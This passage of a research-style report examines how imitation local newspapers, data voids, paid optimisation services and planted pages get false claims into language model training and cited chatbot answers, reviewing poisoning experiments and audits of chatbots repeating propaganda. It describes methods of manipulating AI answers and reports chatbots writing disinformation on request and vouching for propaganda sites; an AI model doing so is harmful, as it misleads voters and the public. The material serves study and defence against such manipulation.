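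Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. Most of the text reached the collection by other routes, so a model would not usually have seen it under a state outlet's name. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) that models "separate the message from the messenger".

Waight and colleagues further trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on Chinese documents and asked it 144 questions about China. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80 per cent of the time. Other news from state-controlled media, matched by subject and date, had a weaker effect, which suggests that the subject alone does not explain the result.

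The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English and translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each question had been asked in, judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. For questions that were not about China, the figure was about 50 per cent. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mainly there, models also tended to favour a government more in its own language if its media were less free. This last pattern is a correlation. The extra training may also not closely resemble what companies do.

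The research shows that a large amount of one-sided text about a narrow subject can change a model's answers. It measured favourability rather than belief in false statements, and did not test whether the outlets' routine news made their political coverage more effective. A mixed-content site would need far more than 20 articles to match that amount of text.

### What works against a planted claim

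Text that contradicts a planted claim can reduce a model's belief in it. When Mayne and colleagues added corrections, such as the name of the real 100 metres champion, average belief fell to 39.9 per cent. In the discussion below their post, one of the team recalled a further test in which half the documents supported a claim and half plainly denied it, and belief in the more absurd claims was close to zero.

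Truth alone gives a claim only a limited advantage in training. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave the right solution 59 per cent of the probability, compared with 50 per cent for a model that merely copied frequencies. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the right solution got no advantage at any model size, except with one kind of rule. Mathematical errors are very different from false news, but the result suggests that 20 articles telling the same false story would be harder for training to discount than 20 that contradicted one another.

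Repetition also matters because models can forget what they learn. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes earlier research by Chang and colleagues in which a model learned fictional facts a little at each exposure and then gradually lost them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) kept such facts in a one-billion-parameter model by adjusting how much text about them it inserted as training went on. A story that appears only a few times early in training may therefore be largely forgotten.

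If the subject is obscure, like the council candidate, the training text may contain nothing that contradicts the claim, but the claim will also appear there very few times. A larger network could publish more versions of it.

After pretraining, developers also train models to follow instructions and behave well, but this does not necessarily undo the effects of earlier training. Waight and colleagues gave their models standard English-language training of this kind after training them on the Chinese documents, and the change in favourability remained. Later training could still help by teaching a model to respond that it has no information about an obscure candidate. However, a chatbot that does so will often search the web, where it may find the site's false articles.

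## Do retrieval and ranking favour such sites?

Accurate filler gives a planted claim little direct help in a search. Search systems mostly score pages on how well they match a query, so when somebody asks about the council candidate, the invented site's 20 false articles are ranked mostly on their own text. The 980 accurate ones may help indirectly, because search engines also assess whole sites and tend to find new pages sooner on an established site. In an October 2026 experiment, whether chatbots used a page depended very heavily on which site it was on. No published study appears to have tested how much of a site's advantage can come from accurate filler.

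### From a question to a cited answer

An *answer engine* is a chatbot or search page that looks things up on the web and writes an answer with citations. Suppose a voter asks one whether the candidate, Whitlock, can be trusted with the town's money. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) describes the steps an answer engine usually follows.

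A language model first turns the question into several searches, such as "Whitlock town council" and "Whitlock finances". The wording of these searches affects which pages can turn up, although the model has not assessed any source yet. If the voter's question repeats a phrase from one of the false articles, the searches will probably favour those articles.

The searches go to an index, a search engine's store of the pages it has crawled. A page outside the index cannot appear in the answer, however relevant or true it is. Search engines do not check facts before they add a page, but they tend to crawl well-known and frequently updated sites more often than unknown ones, so a rough kind of authority already matters at this stage.

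A ranker then orders the matching pages. BM25, a widely used formula, counts the query's words on each page and gives rare words more weight. If *n* of the *N* pages in an index contain a word, its weight is ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)). Suppose that in an index of a million pages, 50,000 contain "council" and 40 contain "Whitlock". "Council" then has a weight of 3.0 and "Whitlock" 10.1. The petrol stories contain neither word, so they score zero. The 20 false articles all contain "Whitlock", so they compete mainly with the 20 other pages that do. Newer rankers compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so a page can match a query without sharing its words. Both methods measure how relevant a page is to the query, but not whether its claims are true.

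Search engines often add a measure of authority. Google's is unusually well documented because of the US government's antitrust case against it. One exhibit, the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), contains notes of how Hyung-Jin Kim explained the ranking to an expert in the case. A *topicality* score measures how relevant a page is to the query, using the links to it, the words on it and how long earlier visitors stayed. A *quality* score reflects how trustworthy the page seems. It depends mostly on the site and changes little between queries. One input is PageRank, which Kim described as the distance from a known good source.

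Answer engines may not use the full ranking. In September 2025 the US District Court for the District of Columbia, in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), described a system called FastSearch that supplies web results to Google's Gemini models. According to the passage quoted in Search Engine Journal, FastSearch is faster than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower quality. One commentator in the same article thinks it also uses fewer signals about each site. If so, a site's authority may have less effect on which sources a chatbot uses than on ordinary Google results.

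Finally, the model reads a few of the pages, or summaries of them, and writes its answer. The system can't test whether anything is true until this stage, when it can compare the passages with one another and with what the model learned in training. This check is useful for a famous politician, but the model may have learned nothing about Whitlock in training, and the passages may all come from the same site.

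### Data voids

A *data void* is a search subject on which little or no reliable material exists, so that a single page can dominate the results. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, gave the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page was mostly material that services such as AccuWeather and City-Data generate automatically for every town in the country. Almost nobody searched for the place, and the researchers judged that a new website could reach the first page fairly easily. Position matters because users went on to a second page in fewer than 3 per cent of Bing queries.

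A void can also open suddenly. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had falsely linked the gunman to Antifa, the left-wing protest movement, and the claim had reached the first page of search results. Newsweek then ran a headline about the rumour, but search results cut the headline short, so it read as a report that Antifa was responsible.

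Local politics has all the conditions for a data void, though Golebiewski and boyd did not discuss local candidates. Thousands of reporters may cover a presidential election without writing anything about Whitlock. If a town has lost its newspaper, the only sources on a council candidate may be a campaign page, an entry on the official list of candidates and a few mentions in the minutes of meetings. Interest rises for only a few weeks before the vote, which leaves little time to publish a correction.

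An answer engine can miss good reporting even where it exists. Many reputable newspapers block at least one AI crawler, and if a newspaper blocks the one that fetches pages for answers, the engine can't retrieve its reporting on Whitlock. The imitation newspaper's operators have every reason to allow that crawler.

Google used to warn people about some of these searches. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, collected 1.4 million queries people had shared on social media and ran them in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. A banner warning that the results might not be reliable appeared for 0.021 per cent of the queries in the first round, 0.015 per cent in the second and none in the third. The results hardly improved over that period, with the average quality rating of the sites rising only from 0.782 to 0.792 on a scale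 that ends at 1. A model the researchers trained to recognise low-quality data voids found 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked.

Those queries came from social media, and many concerned conspiracy theories, so the rates do not apply to ordinary searches. The rates may also leave out voids filled by pink slime sites, because Robertson and colleagues judged the results by domain-level ratings, which some of these sites lack.

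### What an established domain adds

Search engines may take weeks to find a single false page about Whitlock on a new website, and the site has no links, visitors or history to suggest that anyone values it. Crawlers already visit a site that has published petrol prices and road closures for years, so they will probably pick up a new article there quickly, and at least some of the site's pages will have attracted links and readers.

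How much this helps the false articles depends on how a search engine assigns credit within a site. In Kim's account, links and visits count towards the relevance of the page they lead to, so a popular petrol page would not make an article about Whitlock more relevant. The quality score is more likely to help, because it belongs mostly to the site. A false article would benefit from the score the rest of the site had earned, much as it benefits from pooled reliability.

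The same score could also penalise filler. Kim started Google's page quality team about 17 years before the call, when Google had a huge problem with *content farms*. These sites paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. Metric Media's 20,000 petrol stories resemble that output, although each one is accurate. Petrol price stories also attract few links from respected sites, so they would add little to a score that uses distance from a known good source.

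Some sites in these networks have the advantage of age. Metric Media's surviving sites from 2019 are about seven years old, and the websites of the real newspapers it bought presumably came with years of links from people who trusted the previous owners. The sites CopyCop added in 2025 have neither age nor inherited links.

### One page in each of 56 data voids

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a site's standing, reported in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They created 56 data voids by inventing harmless claims with little or no existing web coverage, and published one page about each. One page explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Another described "algorithmic sanctuary zones", places where sensors and tracking are switched off.

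Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted page appeared in 31 per cent of the 504 responses. Most of these (28.6 per cent of all responses) used the page's content and linked to it. A few used the content without a link, or listed the link without using the content.

The researchers put the pages on three kinds of site. The high-visibility site was a domain more than six years old that already had links from other sites and pages in Google's index. The medium-visibility sites were new, but the researchers submitted their pages to Google. The low-visibility sites were also new, and search engines had to find them unaided.

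| Visibility | Data voids | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| Medium | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| Low | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the low-visibility pages, the rate was 42.3 per cent. Visibility had by far the strongest effect of anything the researchers varied.

Part of this effect has little to do with reputation. The medium and low groups both used new sites and differed mainly in whether Google had been notified of the pages. The difference between 29 per cent and zero therefore mostly shows that a page must be in an index before a chatbot can find it. An established local news site would usually be indexed without extra effort.

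Comparing the high- and medium-visibility groups comes closer to testing the effect of a site's standing, but the groups differed in domain age, links, existing pages and hosting all at once. Gemini used pages on the old domain more than five times as often as pages on the new sites, while ChatGPT used the old domain's pages slightly less often. The groups also covered different claims, and some claims were much easier to get into answers than others, so ChatGPT's small difference could be due to chance.

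Guerra and colleagues did not vary filler. To isolate its effect, they could have put the same false page on two domains of equal age and with similar links, one full of accurate local stories and the other nearly empty. The old domain already had several pages in the index, so their result is consistent with filler helping, but links or age alone could explain it equally well.

The type of claim also affected how often a page appeared. Pages that attached an invented claim to a recent event had the highest odds of appearing, at 3.6 times the average, while pages supporting conspiracy theories had the lowest, at 0.29 times. The researchers deliberately avoided inventing incidents at real events, so the result for recent events may not apply to a late scandal in a council race, which accuses a real person of something.

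Only 26.8 per cent of the responses that cited or used a planted page included a warning, such as a remark that the claim was unverified. Warnings were more common when the question sounded sceptical (41 per cent) than when it was neutral (16 per cent), but a sceptical tone made little difference to whether the page appeared. The questions contained the invented terms or claims, as if the person asking had already heard them, so someone who asked a general question about air shows might never have encountered the red aircraft. A candidate's name alone, however, may be enough to lead the search to the false articles.

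### Which publishers get cited

Guerra and colleagues chose subjects with almost no competition, whereas Mochizuki and Noguchi studied national political parties, which the web covers extensively. In May 2026 they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with web search, 33 questions about the policies of each of 13 parties in the United States and Japan. They repeated every question for three imaginary users with different political views and knowledge, which gave 3,861 answers.

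The study sorted the cited sources by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. Social platforms and self-owned websites were low-barrier, news media and companies were medium-barrier, and universities and governments were high-barrier. The party's own website and its rivals' websites had separate categories.

The three systems cited very different sources. For American parties, GPT-5 took 67.2 per cent of its citations from the party's own sites and at most 0.1 per cent from low-barrier sources. Gemini took 12.9 per cent of its citations from low-barrier sources for American parties and 17.2 per cent for Japanese parties. Claude relied most on medium-barrier sources, which made up 59.3 per cent of its citations for American parties. The imaginary user's politics made almost no difference to which sources the systems cited.

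Whether a party was in power mattered more. On questions about the Republicans, the governing party, the party's own sites supplied 10.3 per cent of GPT-5's citations and 0.9 per cent of both Claude's and Gemini's. For the opposition parties, the figures were 86.8 per cent for GPT-5, 21.3 for Claude and 19.8 for Gemini. Mochizuki and Noguchi suggest that a governing party's own pages make up a smaller share of the search results because so many other people write about it.

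The study's categories are less informative about imitation newspapers. The researchers had language models identify each publisher from its address and registration details, and decided themselves only when the models disagreed. They meant fake news sites to count as low-barrier, but if the models classified North Boston News as a newspaper, its citations would go into the medium group, as though an editor checked its stories. The study also recorded who published each source without checking the source's accuracy, so it shows where false material could enter an answer but not how often it does.

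In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 120 questions to ten answer engines before publishing material of their own. Six of the engines were from the Chinese-language web and four from the English-language web, and together they gave 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. The 20 domains that each system cited most received between 20.5 and 70.8 per cent of its citations. Many of these domains belonged to platforms where anyone can open an account. The researchers tried 22 such platforms and found that 15 had low or medium barriers to both registering and posting.

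When researchers posted articles about an invented concept on the favoured platforms, eight of the ten systems cited them within seven days. Competition from existing material seemed to weaken the effect. After first citing the researchers' articles, a system cited them in 62.9 per cent of responses about the invented concept, but in only 18.8 per cent of responses on a matter of opinion that others had already written about. The two subjects differed in other ways, so competition may not explain the whole gap.

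Liu and colleagues also compared platforms using five pairs of matched articles about obscure places. The article on the favoured platform appeared first every time. The most successful of the less favoured platforms needed 20 posts before any system picked one up. A self-hosted website with 40 posts was still uncited after a week.

This is evidence against the idea that volume alone quickly makes a new site visible. It is weaker evidence about Metric Media, because the 40 posts were all about the same subject and a week is too short for a site to build links or a history. The self-hosted site also did worse than the new sites in the study by Guerra and colleagues, which had 25 days and were hosted by GitHub, a well-known software-sharing platform.

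Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more. Citations fell, but several systems continued to cite the deleted pages. This matters for PAPERWALL, the Chinese network that deleted its attacks on critics some time after publishing them. An answer engine could keep repeating a planted claim after the site again looks like a harmless collection of press releases.

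### Results that mix true and false pages

Researchers running live experiments cannot control what else a search returns, so some build the whole collection of pages themselves. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) started with 1,000 questions and ten real web pages for each. They added AI-written pages one at a time until these made up 67 per cent of the collection, and recorded which pages reached the top ten.

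In one version, the added pages were competent summaries of the real ones, like those from a content farm. They took about 80 per cent of the top ten places, more than their share of the collection, whether the ranker was BM25 or a language model. The final answers were about as accurate as before, at roughly 70 per cent, so someone who checked only the answers would not have noticed that most of the sources had changed.

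In the other version, a language model replaced names and numbers in the added pages with plausible wrong ones. BM25 gave these pages 24 per cent of the top places when they made up half the collection and 19 per cent when they made up two-thirds. The language model ranker let in fewer than one in a thousand. Even when BM25 put false pages in the top ten, the model that wrote the answers cited them at most 0.5 per cent of the time.

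These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Every question had ten competing pages from Google's top results, so none of the subjects was a data void. The false pages also began as clickbait, with no real page to draw on, whereas the content-farm pages summarised pages that already ranked well. The language model may have rejected the false pages because they were less useful, not because they were wrong. The false articles about Whitlock, by contrast, would be sober and relevant, and might have no competing pages.

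Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, varied the passages the models read and left out ranking. GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 model, both well behind current systems, answered 100 questions about common misconceptions, first from memory and then with three short passages. None, one, two or all three of the passages were false. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong answer to a question it had got right from memory.

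| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The errors in the first row are the most surprising, because those passages came from Wikipedia. Yigit-Sert selected them by automatic search, so some may have been incomplete or irrelevant, and the models apparently followed them anyway. One false passage added only 4 to 6 percentage points to that baseline, so a single planted article among good sources may do limited damage. With only 100 questions, though, the increase for GPT-4o amounts to three extra errors, and the models started out knowing the right answer.

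### What persuades a model once it has the page

Early research suggested that models judged passages mainly by relevance. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan and colleagues gave models of the time, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, web passages that disagreed about a contentious question, and recorded how often each model's answer agreed with each passage. A passage's readability and range of vocabulary did not predict how often it won. For every model except GPT-4, the best predictor was how similar the passage's embedding was to the question's. If current models behaved the same way, an article all about Whitlock's finances would beat a careful newspaper profile that mentioned them in passing.

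An industry has grown up around such preferences. *Generative engine optimisation* (GEO) means designing or placing web content so that answer engines are more likely to cite it, much as search engine optimisation aims at higher rankings. Many GEO customers are ordinary businesses. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies offering this kind of service and paid one of them $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within an hour after the company delivered 13 posts, the Chinese chatbot Doubao had cited one and repeated its made-up details. This was a single purchase, so it does not show how often such services succeed.

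Guerra and colleagues tested whether the features that GEO advice recommends make a page more likely to be retrieved and cited. They examined pages that ChatGPT retrieved while working on difficult research questions, 229 of which it cited and 9,358 of which it did not. Pages with accurate technical terms, statistics and references were more likely to be retrieved and cited, while pages with fluent prose were less likely to be. These are correlations, and the features may just be more common on pages that answer hard questions.

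In the data voids, the same kinds of features had no detectable effect. Only ten of the 56 pages lacked these features, so the researchers could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds but not a smaller effect. When almost nothing else exists on a subject, the model has few alternatives, so a page's style may matter little.

Newer systems do seem to respond to a source's apparent authority. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested *deep research* agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. They added false documents to the search results for 100 research tasks and checked whether the final report adopted the false conclusion. No report did so without a false document, but one false document raised the rate to 54.7 per cent, on average across six combinations of software and language model. Adding more false documents raised the average only slightly,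 and never above 61 per cent.

A document's position in the search results barely mattered. False documents succeeded 66.2 per cent of the time when they came first and 64.5 per cent when they came last. The named institution mattered more. The success rate was 61.0 per cent for high-authority institutions and 46.2 per cent for low-authority ones. Style had the largest effect. Documents that looked like research papers succeeded 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with 53.0 per cent for blogs, 44.0 per cent for news articles and 37.5 per cent for social media posts.

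A planted story presented as a newspaper article would therefore have a moderate chance of persuading these agents, and a name like North Boston News carries less authority than that of a research institute. In a separate test of Google's Gemini Deep Research, the rate fell from 54 per cent with high-authority institutions to 8 per cent with low-authority ones. But Zhu and colleagues supplied the false documents themselves, so the agent received every one. A fake research institute with no website, links or history might persuade a model more easily than a fake newspaper, but it might never appear in the model's search results.

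## How often do deployed chatbots cite or repeat such sites?

In a September 2026 audit, nearly half of chatbots' answers to election questions cited a partisan site that resembled a local newspaper. In tests of false claims, chatbots repeated or supported the claims in between 5 per cent and about a third of answers. The rates vary partly because researchers asked different questions and scored the answers differently. None of these tests isolated the effect of the accurate content that such sites publish alongside planted material.

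### Citing, repeating, debunking and disclosing

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether Whitlock, the council candidate, misused the town's money, as the invented site falsely reports. The chatbot might cite the site by naming or linking to it, repeat the claim as fact, debunk the claim, or disclose who owns the site. One answer can do several of these things, such as linking to the site while debunking its story. It can also repeat the story without any link.

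Some studies merge these outcomes into one score. In May 2026 the company Forum AI tested four chatbots with more than 3,100 questions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error, so more than half must have failed only for bias or their sources. The headline of Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter article by one of Forum AI's experts, says the tools "are wrong 90% of the time", though the text explains that citing a foreign state-controlled outlet also counts as a flaw.

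Counting citations can also miss some of a site's influence. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 14,000 real conversations with models that could search the web. It reports that these models often answer without crediting pages they have read, so a planted story could affect an answer without appearing among its links.

### Partisan local sites before the 2026 midterms

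The most relevant audit is by NewsGuard's analysts, who published it in Politico on 25 September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives a second-hand account of it. The analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving twelve partisan sites that resemble local news, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2 per cent cited at least one such site, and only one answer called a cited site partisan.

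| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages are consistent with 24 answers from each chatbot. If that is the sample size, Copilot and Claude differ by one answer, so the order in the middle of the table means little.

The audit counted any answer that cited a partisan site, even if both the answer and the cited article were accurate. NewsGuard uses the term "pink slime" broadly and has applied it to outlets such as Courier Newsroom, which employs real reporters. The more worrying result is that at least 80 of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site did not identify it as partisan. In 7.7 per cent of all answers, such a site was the only source named in the text, although other links sometimes followed.

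The names of two Alaskan sites reveal little about who owns them. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, part of a Democratic-leaning network, and The Alaska Navigator belongs to the Republican-aligned One Nation. The Juneau Independent, a real local outlet, reported on the sites in August and had to explain that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent. After that report, a chatbot could have found the owners by searching the web. The Alaska Independent had registered its website only on 30 May, so it had little of the history that may help older sites in search results.

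Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 per cent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 per cent. According to Novaknown, NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period. The difference may reflect how much material was available rather than a political preference in the chatbots.

Because the prompts involved these twelve sites, 48.2 per cent is not an estimate for election questions in general. States United, an American election protection organisation, studied nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections in six states in late 2025 and early 2026. Wikipedia supplied more than 12 per cent of all links in 2026 and was the main source for questions about candidates, but a candidate for a small town's council is unlikely to have a Wikipedia article.

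Many people might see such answers. In a Pew Research Center survey in February 2026, 13 per cent of American adults said they used chatbots to get news. The midterm audit did not measure whether anyone believed the answers or voted differently because of them.

### Imitation newspapers in 2024

In an earlier NewsGuard audit, from June 2024, Sadeghi tested whether ten chatbots would repeat 19 false stories from imitation newspapers in Dougan's Russian-linked network. The audit used 570 prompts, three per story for each chatbot: a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and a request from a "malign actor" for help producing disinformation.

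| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim as fact | 152 | 26.7% |
| Repeated it with a caution | 29 | 5.1% |
| Debunked it | 245 | 43.0% |
| Did not answer | 144 | 25.3% |

NewsGuard's headline figure of 32 per cent combines the first two rows. It counts both chatbots that were fooled by a website and chatbots that wrote propaganda on request, which were not necessarily fooled. One "malign actor" prompt asked for the title and summary of a news article about an invented whistleblower, and eight of the ten chatbots complied. Sadeghi does not give separate totals for the three kinds of prompt, but if the same share of all 190 such requests succeeded, they would account for 152 of the 181 failures.

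Chatbots also failed on neutral questions. When asked about Greg Robertson, the Secret Service agent who apparently never existed, several repeated the wiretap story and cited the Flagstaff Post and the Houston Post. One chatbot said ChicagoChron.com, part of the network, had "a reputation for accuracy", and another called an article in The Houston Post a "credible news report". These answers gave the sites unearned credibility, which is worse than failing to mention the owner.

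The story about Zelenskyy's yachts had much less success. Nearly all the chatbots refuted it and cited credible fact-checks. By then the story had spread widely enough to attract fact-checkers, while some of the network's other stories had received far less attention.

These results are mainly of historical interest because the companies have since replaced or substantially changed the models. But NewsGuard's regular tests of false claims in the news do not show steady improvement. The failure rate rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent a year later, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). In January 2026, NewsGuard put it at more than 28 per cent. The claims change each round, so differences in their difficulty may explain some of the movement.

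### The Pravda network and "LLM grooming"

The Pravda network's websites translate and repost material from pro-Kremlin sources in bulk. The network relies on this volume rather than neutral filler, so it is a useful comparison but a poor example of a mixed-content site.

The network is central to a dispute over *LLM grooming*, the practice of flooding the web with false claims in the hope that language models will absorb them in training or find them in searches. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the network 33 per cent of the time, and presented this as evidence that the network had "infected" Western AI tools.

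Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a different conclusion. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They used four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely followed very specific stories on Pravda sites.

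Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation, and the rest presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one of the 30 explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

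Copilot produced almost all the citations of the Pravda network, but Gemini gave most of the answers that supported the network's false claims. It did so in 13.5 per cent of its answers, which works out at 14 of the 21 such answers across all the chatbots. An audit that counted only citations would have found almost no problem with Gemini.

Gemini was also the least consistent. Its answers to the same prompt differed in 17 per cent of comparisons on whether they supported a false claim, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for the others. Gemini's score on a test that uses each question only once could therefore change noticeably if the test were repeated.

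### Why one audit found 33 per cent and the other 5

The choice of prompts does not seem to fully explain the difference. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters, and for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme. But they also put five of NewsGuard's prompts to the chatbots 32 times each, which produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 supporting answers had come from those five prompts, the rate would have been only 13 per cent.

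Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard counted some answers that repeated a claim but flagged it as disinformation. In NewsGuard's 2024 audit, for example, leaving out answers with cautions would lower the rate from 32 to 27 per cent. Alyukov and colleagues recorded only whether an answer supported the claim, so an evasive answer could pass. Counting the roughly ten "conflicting reports" answers as failures would raise their rate to about 7 per cent.

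Those differences in scoring are too small to explain the whole gap. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, while the other audit tested four and did not reuse all of NewsGuard's prompts, which probably explains the rest. The two audits took place within weeks of each other, so changes to the models are a less likely cause.

The effect of language is harder to assess. English is the Pravda network's main language, and Alyukov and colleagues used only English prompts, so the low rate they found may not apply to other languages. In a separate audit of pro-China falsehoods, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots spread them 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English.

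### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, or poorly covered subjects. All 34 citations came from the ten prompts about narrow claims, and none from the three about widely debunked ones. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts. A user would normally have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject to see a Pravda site.

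The two explanations are compatible, though. A void leaves a chatbot with nothing better to cite, and a network that translates everything it can find will have pages that fill many voids, whether or not its operators aimed at them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but say Pravda would then concentrate more on niche subjects than it does. That is a reasonable argument against precise targeting, but a weaker one against the idea that the network fills voids by chance because it publishes so much.

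Their test also provides more evidence about search than about training, because a chatbot would not normally link to text it absorbed in training. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 did not rely on a Pravda link. Several chatbots supported the same false claims, so it is unlikely that each made them up independently. The claims could have come from other websites, uncited pages or training data.

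These results fit well with a narrow version of the grooming claim, in which the network's pages sometimes reach an answer on a subject because nobody else has covered it. Whether the operators planned this matters little to a reader who asks about such a subject. The results give little support to the strongest version of the claim, that the network has broadly changed what chatbots say about the war in Ukraine.

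### A Russian front organisation

A July 2026 study by Demos, a British think tank, examined claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group. Estelle Nilsson-Julien reported the results for Euronews in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, set up the group in 2021. It claims to investigate discrimination and persecution, and both the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. In NewsGuard's 2024 audit, one chatbot cited it as having "verified" an invented forced fertilisation programme in Ukraine.

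Demos researchers prompted five models in English, French and German about 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles. In 16.6 per cent of answers, the models endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 per cent of answers discussed the subject without warning about the sanctioned source, and 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims in some way. All five models cited the foundation favourably at least once. GPT-4.1 Mini cited it as evidence that Ukraine was sending processed human meat to military warehouses and shops.

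A model might have been expected to doubt claims this lurid without checking the source. But the tests did not closely match the chatbots the public uses. OpenAI objected that its model had since been retired and had been available only through the developer interface, not in ChatGPT. Mistral, a French AI company, said the researchers had tested its raw model rather than its finished assistant, which does extra reasoning and checks the context. The results are therefore better evidence about the underlying models than about current chatbots.

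The foundation is also more like the fake research institute than the fake newspaper. It gains credibility by posing as an investigator, so it doesn't need to publish everyday information such as petrol prices.

### Six public chatbots in summer 2026

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of finished products with more encouraging results. In mid-July, NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, 30 questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the narrative was true. None asked the chatbot to write propaganda.

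On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately somewhere in the text and reach the right conclusion. For instance, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had shelled. All six chatbots corrected the false premise.

The remaining quarter or so included muddled answers as well as complete failures. When asked about wounded Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. A pro-Russian video had imitated the magazine's branding. Meta AI did not say until its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. Under NewsGuard's 2024 system, this answer would probably have counted as repeating the claim with caution,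 and so toward the headline failure rate.

NPR also collected ordinary search results for the same questions. A search failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically. Chatbots left the claim entirely unchallenged less often than these searches did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims they covered, while Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs. Chatbots and search engines linked to state-controlled or state-aligned media at broadly similar rates.

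State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. NewsGuard found a similar connection in an earlier 2026 audit. Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 15 per cent of its answers to typical users' questions, and it cited Russian state-affiliated media in each of those answers. The connection does not prove that the sources caused the errors. State media may be the only outlets covering an obscure claim, and the model may also have less evidence to reject it.

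Morgan Wack, one of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, has found in other work that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. All 15 narratives in the test had spread on both websites and social media, and NewsGuard had prepared a fact-check of each. Fact-checkers might never cover a false story about Whitlock, so chatbots would probably do worse on it.

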